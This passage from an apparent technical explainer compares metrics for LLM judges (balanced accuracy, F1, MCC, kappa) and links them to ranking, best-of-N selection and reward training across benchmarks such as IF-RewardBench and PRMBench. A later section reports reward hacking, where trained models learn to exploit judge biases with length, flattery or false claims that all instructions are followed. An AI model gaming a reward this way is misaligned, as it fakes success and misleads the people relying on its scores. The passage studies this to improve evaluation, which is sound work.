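In balanced accuracy, one missed violation weighs as much as 917/83, or about 11, wrongly flagged safe responses. If only 1% of the responses were violations, it would weigh as much as 99. This ratio depends on the make-up of the test set and need not match how much harm each error does to a particular user. A user who knows those harms can multiply each by the expected number of errors of that kind and choose the judge with the lower total.

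The choice of score also affects how instruction-following judges compare. When QwQ-32B judges one constraint at a time instead of the whole checklist, its average F1 on EvalCritic falls from 0.778 to 0.765, but its balanced accuracy rises from 0.754 to 0.776. Whether GPT-4.1 or QwQ-32B ranks higher on TRACE can also depend on which of these two scores is used.

### How often do the two scores disagree?

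*RubricEval* reports both balanced accuracy and average F1, and the two metrics rank some judges differently. On its hard portion, OpenAI's o3 scores higher than Gemini-3-Pro on balanced accuracy (84.81 to 83.04) but lower on average F1 (79.10 to 79.51).

How Pan and colleagues selected the hard cases favours o3. The hard portion consists of cases on which the panel's four judges stayed divided and its two reviewers, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, agreed. (In the easy portion, the four disagreed when they judged whole checklists but agreed when they judged one constraint at a time.) The gold labels on the hard portion are therefore o3's own earlier verdicts, although o3 could see the other models' reasoning when it gave them. The selection works against the four original judges, since at least one of them was wrong on every hard case. Three of the four, or closely related models, also appear in the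 results, with balanced accuracies of only 56% to 63%.

The disagreement between the two scores also comes from how Pan and colleagues combined the results. Each cell gives balanced accuracy and then average F1:

| Type of instruction | Hard cases | o3 | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several constraints in one request | 316 | 87.35 / 82.22 | 81.56 / 78.08 |
| Constraints that depend on one another | 110 | 80.97 / 67.09 | 83.93 / 76.22 |
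| Longer conversations | 431 | 88.50 / 87.20 | 87.77 / 84.53 |
| System prompts | 595 | 82.42 / 79.89 | 78.89 / 79.22 |
| Published overall score | 1,452 | 84.81 / 79.10 | 83.04 / 79.51 |

Within each type of instruction, the same judge leads on both scores. The overall scores are unweighted means of the four rows, so the 110 cases with interdependent constraints count as much as the 595 with system prompts. Gemini-3-Pro leads by nine points of average F1 on those 110 cases, which is enough to put it ahead overall. If the rows were weighted by number of cases, o3 would also lead on average F1, by 81.6 to 80.3.

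Elsewhere in the results, balanced accuracy and average F1 rank some judges differently. On the easy requests with several constraints, gpt-oss-120b leads Qwen3-235B on balanced accuracy (89.84 to 87.24) but trails it on average F1 (87.24 to 88.56). On the hard cases with system prompts, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini-3-Pro also swap places, but the differences are less than one point. In *RubricEval*, the rankings mostly differ for judges that are close together. Both scores are far higher for o3 than for GPT-4o, which has a balanced accuracy of 56% and an average F1 of 50%.

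### Matthews correlation, kappa and the harmonic mean

Three other scores also combine results on passes and failures. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels, with each pass counted as 1 and each failure as 0:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It ranges from −1 to 1. The second score is Cohen's kappa, and the third is the harmonic mean of positive and negative F1, which Sitarz (2022), in *Extending F1 metric, probabilistic approach*, proposed under the name P4. It equals the harmonic mean of precision and recall on both classes. The table compares all three with the earlier scores, using the judges from Collot and colleagues' main example:

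| Score | Judge A | Judge B | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.807 | 0.746 | 0.5 |
| MCC | 0.427 | 0.423 | 0 by convention |
| Average F1 | 0.681 | 0.707 | 0.478 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.379 | 0.416 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean of the F1 scores | 0.604 | 0.629 | 0 |

MCC puts the two judges almost level, as the comparison of standard errors did. This is not a coincidence. If *p* is the share of gold passes and *q* is the share of cases the judge passes, Chicco and colleagues show that

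MCC = *J* × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))]

The random variation in a measured pass rate is proportional to √[*q*(1 − *q*)]. For judges tested on the same set, MCC is therefore proportional to *J* divided by that variation. MCC indicates how easily a judge can detect a small difference between two models whose pass rates are close to the test set's base rate. In Collot and colleagues' other example, MCC is 0.35 for judge A and 0.41 for judge B, which is why A would need more responses.

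Chicco and colleagues recommend MCC as the default because it is high only when precision and recall are high on both classes. But they advise against using it to compare classifiers across test sets with different base rates, and recommend *J* instead. For example, a classifier that labels 70% of each class correctly has an MCC of 0.4 on an evenly split set. A better classifier that labels 80% of each class correctly has an MCC of only 0.3 on a set where 5% of cases are positive.

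Kappa has the same numerator as MCC but divides it by the arithmetic mean of *p*(1 − *q*) and *q*(1 − *p*), while MCC uses their geometric mean. Kappa is therefore never further from zero than MCC, and the two are equal only when the judge passes as many cases as the gold labels do (or when both are 0). Judge A rejects 19.6% of the responses although only 8.3% are violations, and this mismatch lowers its kappa more than B's.

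Collot and colleagues argue that kappa is unsuitable for choosing judges, because correcting for chance agreement is irrelevant when the truth is known. This argument is strong for labels from a program that counts words, but weaker for subjective constraints, where the gold labels are also fallible opinions. Their other objection, that kappa depends on the base rate, applies in both cases.

The harmonic mean of the two F1 scores penalises neglect of one class most heavily, because it is close to 0 whenever either score is. Qwen-2.5-72B's average F1 on EvalCritic is 0.56, but its harmonic mean is 0.42. IF-Critic's two scores are similar, so its average is 0.87 and its harmonic mean is 0.86. The harmonic mean makes a lenient judge easier to notice, but it still depends on the base rate and ranks judge B higher in the example.

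Sitarz compares P4 with rescaled versions of MCC and *J*. In one test, a classifier labels about 90% of each class correctly, but only 0.5% of cases are positive, so only 4% of its positive verdicts are correct. P4 is 0.15 and the original MCC is 0.18. The rescaled MCC is 0.59, because rescaling moves the score of a guessing classifier from 0 to 0.5. This makes P4 seem to give a much clearer warning than MCC.

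### What to report for each purpose

| Purpose | Most useful scores |
|---|---|
| Measuring a model's pass rate | TPR and TNR on that model's responses, and a corrected rate with its interval |
| Choosing a judge to compare models, with very many responses to judge | Balanced accuracy or *J* |
| Choosing a judge to compare models, with few responses to judge | MCC, on a test set with a similar base rate |
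| Comparing judges from test sets with different base rates | TPR, TNR and balanced accuracy |
| Sending rejected responses to human reviewers | Precision and recall on failures, at the base rate expected in use |
| Comparing judges on one fixed test set | Positive and negative F1, with the scores for approving and rejecting everything |

Balanced accuracy removes the effect of the base rate, but it doesn't make scores on an easy set of failures comparable with scores on a hard one. Like average F1, it also doesn't show which class a judge handles worse when it is reported alone. A judge that accepts 95% of passes and catches 55% of failures has the same balanced accuracy as one with the two rates reversed.

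The four counts for each judge are the most useful thing a benchmark can publish, because every score in the table can be calculated from them. Separate F1 scores are only a partial substitute, because they yield the counts only if they come from a single pooled table and the class sizes are known. If the benchmark is used to compare models, it should also publish the counts separately for each model, because a judge with the same overall accuracy on two models may still be more lenient towards one of them.

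## Do higher scores mean a more reliable and useful judge?

Developers use judges to measure pass rates, but also to rank responses, pick the best of several and supply training rewards. In tests of instruction following, judges with higher F1 scores are usually better at ranking and picking responses. In a test of reasoning steps, there was no such link. The training experiments so far don't isolate the effect of either F1 score.

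### Ranking responses and choosing the best one

*IF-RewardBench* measures ranking with Kendall's correlation. In its simplest form, without ties, it is

correlation = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

By this formula, Gemini-3-Pro's score of 0.609 would mean it orders about 80% of pairs correctly, while the human checkers' 0.755 would mean about 88%. Wen and colleagues use a version that adjusts for ties.

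They also ran a more practical test with 300 new instructions from an online chat service. For each instruction, one of 16 models wrote eight responses, and the judge chose the one it judged to meet the most constraints on the checklist. The result is the share of constraints that the chosen response met according to human annotators. If several responses tied, the result used their average.

| Judge | Positive F1 | Negative F1 | Kendall's correlation | Best of eight |
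|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human checkers* | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.851 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.838 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.817 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.820 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.865 | 0.455 | 0.356 | 0.824 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.811 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 | 0.808 |
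| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.751 | 0.297 | 0.089 | 0.811 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 | 0.807 |

Average F1 and Kendall's correlation put the 14 judges in almost the same order, with only two of the 91 pairs reversed. Positive F1 alone reverses three pairs and negative F1 alone reverses four, so the comparison with Kendall's correlation gives no reason to prefer any one of the three F1 scores. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the F1 scores and Kendall's correlation are based on the same verdicts.

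The best-of-eight test is more independent, since it uses new instructions and responses. Among the 12 judges tested with checklists, the judge with the higher negative F1 also had the better result in 60 of 66 pairs. But the differences in results are small. Six judges with negative F1 between 0.15 and 0.34 all scored between 0.807 and 0.811 on the test, so a higher negative F1 made almost no difference among weak judges. One likely reason is that lenient judges give many responses full marks and then cannot choose between them.

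Judges can also compare whole responses in pairs, without a checklist. Eight of the 12 judges chose better responses this way. GLM-4.6 improved from 0.817 to 0.837, even though its Kendall's correlation on the benchmark was 0.270 with this method, against 0.422 with checklists. Direct comparison probably leaves fewer ties. The benchmark includes instructions where the system prompt conflicts with the user's request, and on these, most judges that compared whole responses tended to prefer the wrong response. Such conflicts may have been rarer among the new instructions.

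### Why *PRMBench* found no link

Song and colleagues ran a similar experiment with seven models trained to score reasoning steps. Each model chose among eight solutions to each maths problem by multiplying the scores it gave to the steps. The correlation between the models' results and their PRMScore, which is close to average F1, was −0.05. Math-Shepherd-7B had the lowest PRMScore (47.0) but chose correctly 74.3% of the time, the second-best result. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had the highest PRMScore (65.5) and chose correctly 73.4% of the time.

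This is weak evidence that the two abilities are unrelated, because a moderate link might exist without showing up. All seven selection results were between 72.7% and 75.1%, and with so few models, a correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6 could arise by chance.

There are also good reasons to expect a weaker link between F1 and selection in *PRMBench* than in *IF-RewardBench*. Selection in *PRMBench* counts only the final answer, while the PRMScore also penalises a judge for failing to flag redundant steps and errors that don't change the answer. The F1 scores depend on each model's cut-off, but selection uses the step scores directly, so a model with a badly placed cut-off can have a low F1 and still rank solutions well. In *IF-RewardBench*, the F1 scores and the selection test both concern whether responses meet constraints, and the judges differ much more in ability.

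Song and colleagues see the result as a warning that a model trained on a judge's scores could learn to produce flawed reasoning that earns high rewards, because the judge can often pick a solution with the right answer without noticing faulty steps.

### False acceptances limit selection

Selection and F1 also differ in how they treat the two kinds of error. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyses a judge that checks *N* responses to the same task, after which the system submits one of the accepted responses at random. Let *p* be the share of the model's responses that are sound and *s* the share that the judge accepts. If the judge's errors on different responses are independent, then

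chance of submitting a sound response = precision on passes × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*]

The second factor, the chance that the judge accepts at least one response, approaches 1 as *N* grows. The product therefore cannot exceed the judge's precision on passes, however many responses are added. False rejections matter less as *N* grows, because the judge will probably accept another sound response.

The three invented judges below all have an average F1 of about 0.77 when half of the responses are sound. The last three columns show the chance of submitting a sound response:

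| Judge | Sound accepted | Flawed rejected | *N* = 1 | *N* = 4 | *N* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 95% | 30% | 73% | 88% |
| Balanced | 77% | 77% | 39% | 72% | 77% |
| Lenient | 95% | 60% | 48% | 70% | 70% |

The lenient judge is best with one response and worst with eight. Iyengar found the same drawback to strictness in data on AI agents that fix software. With one attempt per problem, submitting every fix solved 32.5% of problems. Submitting only fixes that a judge rated above 0.5 solved 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt. With more attempts, a strict cut-off worked better.

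Taking a majority vote among judges can make selection worse. It lowers precision on passes if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances. On 500 maths problems, Iyengar replaced one verdict from a random judge with the majority of nine verdicts. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 50.7% to 53.4%, a relative increase of 5.2%, compared with only 2.6% for correct answers. About a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges in the pool, so voting made their acceptance more likely. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, voting instead reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

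### Judges as training rewards

In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen and colleagues trained two small models on 18,500 instructions with rewards from three sources. IF-Critic and QwQ-32B judged the constraints on a checklist, and the third source, a Skywork reward model, gave each response a single number. The main training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares responses to the same instruction and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows percentages on three tests of instruction following. For CFBench and SysBench, these are the shares of instructions that the model followed completely:

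| Model and source of rewards | Multi-IF, first turn | CFBench | SysBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 76.1 | 46 | 35.7 |
| Skywork reward model | 75.3 | 50 | 44.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.6 | 54 | 59.3 |
| IF-Critic | 81.9 | 59 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 73.1 | 32 | 37.3 |
| Skywork reward model | 75.6 | 42 | 60.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.7 | 44 | 62.3 |
| IF-Critic | 83.8 | 50 | 66.4 |

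The judge with the higher F1 scores gave better results on all three tests and for both models. The Multi-IF results are the most convincing, because a program checks the responses. GPT-4o judged the other two tests, so its errors may have affected those results. Each training step with IF-Critic also took about a third as long as with QwQ-32B.

IF-Critic's lead was smaller with direct preference optimisation. On the first turn of Multi-IF, the lead was about one point instead of three. This may be because the method used only the best-rated and worst-rated of ten responses, so errors in ordering the other eight had no effect.

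The experiment cannot show that negative F1 caused the improvement. When both judges see the whole checklist, IF-Critic and QwQ-32B accept about 95% of the passes on EvalCritic, but IF-Critic catches 77% of the failures and QwQ-32B only 56%. EvalCritic comes from the same collection as the training instructions, so this comparison suggests that catching failures helped. But if QwQ-32B judged one constraint at a time during training, it would have accepted closer to 83% of passes and caught closer to 72% of failures, so it would have differed from IF-Critic mainly by rejecting more passes. The judges also differ in their training and in which constraints they misjudge. The Skywork model differs even more, since it has no checklist. To isolate negative F1, researchers would have to train the same model with versions of one judge that differ only in how many failures they catch.

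### Random errors mostly slow training

Theory offers a more controlled comparison. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO training with a judge that makes random errors at fixed rates. If *b* is the share of the model's responses that are flawed and *q* is the share that the judge passes, *b* falls at a speed proportional to

*J* / √[*q*(1 − *q*)] × *b*²(1 − *b*)²

where *J* is TPR + TNR − 1. If *J* is positive, the flawed responses eventually disappear, however noisy the judge is. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues tested this on Python programming tasks by adding random errors to the rewards of a small model. As predicted, accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

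Dividing this speed by the speed with a perfect judge gives *J* × √[*b*(1 − *b*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))], which is the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) on the model's current responses. In this theory, a judge with an MCC of 0.5 trains the model half as fast as a perfect judge. On EvalCritic, the counts recovered from the published F1 scores give an MCC of about 0.74 for IF-Critic, 0.58 for QwQ-32B and 0.29 for Qwen-2.5-72B, all with the whole checklist. These values are only a rough guide to training speed, because the theory assumes one verdict per response instead of one per constraint.

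The formula also shows when each kind of error does more harm. Take two judges with a *J* of 0.6. One accepts every sound response but catches only 60% of the flawed ones, while the other catches every flawed response but accepts only 60% of the sound ones:

| Share of sound responses | Speed with the lenient judge | Speed with the strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 77% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
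| 95% | 77% | 26% |

The speeds are relative to a perfect judge. False acceptances slow training most when the model rarely succeeds, and false rejections slow it most when the model usually succeeds. An average F1 measured on one fixed set of responses does not show how the effect of each error changes with the model's success rate.

### Systematic errors can do more damage

Judges make systematic errors. If a judge always accepts a certain kind of flawed response, a model trained with it can learn to produce more of them, which raises the judge's error rate during training. In an experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker's initial error rate did not predict the training outcome. The checker accepted wrong numerical answers close to the correct one, either on both sides of it or on only one. The one-sided version accepted a smaller range of answers, so it made fewer false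 acceptances at first, but it led to worse training results. The false acceptance rate rose close to 100% with both versions.

Not every systematic error leads to such a collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined naturally faulty program tests, which consistently reward certain wrong programs. Over 400 training steps, the share of rewards that small models earned from wrong code did not grow, and the models improved with or without the faulty tests. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models or longer training might give a different result.

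It is also unclear which kind of error does more harm in practice. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), some code judges that accepted most correct programs still gave poor training rewards. But the researchers trained only once with each judge, and they caution that the results don't show that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections.

One option is to trust only a judge's rejections. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that when a model checked its own answers, nearly all its rejections were correct, but a substantial share of the answers it accepted were wrong. The paper therefore proposes treating rejected answers as reliable examples of failure and accepted answers as unlabelled. A judge's suitability for this method depends on its precision on failures, which negative F1 combines with recall. A judge that catches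 few failures but is nearly always right when it rejects would have a low negative F1 and could still be useful for this method.

### Responses that exploit the judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

The judge might be biased towards long responses, flattery or claims of success, such as the remark "all instructions are followed", which He and colleagues saw a judge reward. If a model can raise its score more easily by adding these features than by improving its responses, training will teach it to add them. Ordinary test sets are of little use for detecting this risk, because nobody optimised their responses against the judge.

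*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect rewards, gives an example from medicine. As a model was trained with a weak judge, the judge credited it with meeting more and more criteria, but the share of these new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, the share did not rise in this way. Even then, judges that did not see the criteria preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. The stronger judge applied the criteria more accurately, but the criteria did not cover everything that makes a response good. F1 scores do not measure what the criteria leave out, because their gold labels concern only the stated constraints.

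A second, stronger judge that is not used in training can help detect exploitation. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers used one to show that models were learning to get higher scores from the training judge without writing better responses. They reduced the problem by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model could not exploit the same ones each time.

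### Errors that depend on the judged model

A judge's scores can also change when it grades a different model's responses, even if nobody has tried to fool it. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems whose tests miss some errors. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. More able models had more of their wrong programs accepted, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between ability and acceptance rate.

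Adjusting the cut-off may help judges that give a numerical score. Iyengar looked at 19 reward models that scored maths answers by a small and a large Llama model. With a fixed cut-off, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the large model's wrong answers than of the small model's. When the cut-off for each Llama model was set to accept 90% of its correct answers, only nine did so, which is what chance would produce. This adjustment requires labelled answers from each model, and it isn't possible for judges that return only a pass or a failure.

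False rejections can also depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026), a program checked answers to maths problems in several languages by looking for an exact match. It never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected correct ones that the model had formatted unexpectedly. English had the most false rejections for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, while Japanese had the most for Qwen3-8B. A language model judge may be more flexible about format, but an error rate measured on one model's answers may not apply even to those of a larger model from the same family.

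In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen and colleagues found that judges ranked responses from stronger models less accurately, probably because those responses were better and more alike. Collot and colleagues therefore recommend that a labelled test set include responses from several models.

### Do the verdicts stay the same?

A published F1 score usually comes from one set of verdicts. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee and colleagues tested how often those verdicts change when they should not.

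In the first test, each judge answered the same prompt five times with random sampling. The second test changed the order or formatting of the constraints, or the order of the prompt's sections. The third reworded a few phrases in the response or rearranged its text. People checked 282 of these altered responses and kept the 201 that left every correct label unchanged. The second and third tests used no random sampling, so any change in the verdicts came from the change to the prompt or the response.

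In the table, average F1 covers the benchmark's three labels (met, partly met and not met). The column for repeated runs gives the share of constraints on which the five verdicts were not all the same, and the last two columns give the share of verdicts that changed:

| Judge | Average F1 | Repeated runs | Altered prompt | Altered response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 0.637 | 5.2% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
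| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 0.616 | 14.7% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 0.603 | 14.1% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 0.598 | 6.6% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning | 0.585 | 2.9% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.529 | 24.2% | 6.3% | 3.6% |

A higher F1 did not guarantee more stable verdicts. GPT-5.2 had the second-highest F1 in the table but changed its verdict between runs about five times as often as Haiku without reasoning. Reasoning raised Haiku's F1 slightly but made its verdicts much less stable.

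The column for repeated runs overstates instability compared with the other two, because five verdicts have more chances to differ than two. When Lee and colleagues compared the runs two at a time, GPT-5.2's rate was 7.4%, slightly lower than its rate with altered prompts. Judges can also give answers in an unreadable format. Counting these answers as changes raised Llama 3.2 3B's rate with altered prompts from 10.5% to 27.6%.

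GPT-5.2's 14.7% corresponds to about 96 of the 653 constraints, and only 98 constraints in the whole test were partly met or not met. That many changes can noticeably alter the F1 for the rarer labels from one run to the next. Altering prompts or responses made some correct verdicts wrong and some wrong verdicts correct, often in about equal numbers. Stability alone doesn't show that a judge is good, because a judge that approves everything never changes its verdict.

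### Errors in the gold labels

The gold labels also contain errors, and these affect negative F1 most when failures are rare. Suppose a judge is always right but a share *e* of the gold labels is wrong, at random. If *f* is the true share of failures, the judge's expected score is approximately

negative F1 = 2*f*(1 − *e*) / [2*f*(1 − *e*) + *e*]

With 2% of the labels wrong, a perfect judge would have these scores:

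| True share of failures | Positive F1 | Negative F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.83 |

At 5% failures, a set of 1,000 cases has 50 real failures. The label errors turn about 19 passes into failures and one failure into a pass, so more than a quarter of the cases labelled as failures are really passes. This calculation assumes that the judge and the annotators err independently. If they make the same mistakes, which is likely when a similar model wrote the labels, the scores will be too high instead.

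In *IF-RewardBench*, the first two annotators agreed on 92% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.67. If both rejected about the same share of cases, that share was about 14%. Scoring one annotator against the other would then give a positive F1 of about 0.95 but a negative F1 of about 0.72, close to the negative F1 of 0.744 that separate human checkers later scored. A judge with a negative F1 near 0.75 on this benchmark may therefore be about as good as one careful person, even though the score looks mediocre.

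The final labels are more reliable than the first ones, and agreement with them reached 95% in the later cross-check. But the annotators could see the earlier verdicts and the reasons given, which may have made agreement more likely. The labels are probably least certain for constraints on style and social context, where Wen and colleagues found that judges fell furthest behind people. They suggest that a simple pass or fail may not suit these constraints.

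### How large is the sampling error?

Even with perfect labels and stable verdicts, a score would differ on another sample of cases. If the verdicts are independent and *E* is the total number of errors (FP + FN), the approximate variance of negative F1 is

variance = 4 × TN × *E* × (TN + *E*) / (2TN + *E*)⁴

On EvalCritic, IF-Critic has about 310 true negatives and 150 errors, so the formula gives a standard error of 0.016. IF-Critic's negative F1 of 0.806 therefore has a 95% interval of about 0.78 to 0.84, a margin of about 0.03 on either side. The other three test sets have 252 to 320 failures, and their margins are between 0.03 and 0.04. On a test set with only 65 failures, a judge with a negative F1 of 0.70 would have a margin of about 0.09.

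IF-Critic's overall average of 0.866 is more precise because it combines both F1 scores on four test sets. Its margin of error is about 0.011, and Gemini-3-Pro's best average, 0.857, has a similar one. If the two judges' errors were unrelated, the margin of error for the difference between their averages would be about 0.016, which is larger than IF-Critic's lead of 0.009.

The true margin of error is probably smaller, because both judges assessed the same cases and are likely to have found the same ones difficult. But IF-Critic's lead would exceed it only if the sampling errors in the two scores had a correlation of about 0.67 or more. The formula also understates the uncertainty by treating all verdicts as independent, when each response contributes several verdicts and a judge that misunderstands a response may get more than one of them wrong. The overall averages therefore do not establish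 that IF-Critic is the better judge.

The separate scores give a clearer result on one test set, EvalCritic. IF-Critic's negative F1 there is 0.062 higher than the better of Gemini-3-Pro's two scores, and the margin of error for that difference is about 0.045. IF-Critic is therefore probably better at recognising failures on instructions like those in EvalCritic. The same researchers produced both IF-Critic and EvalCritic.
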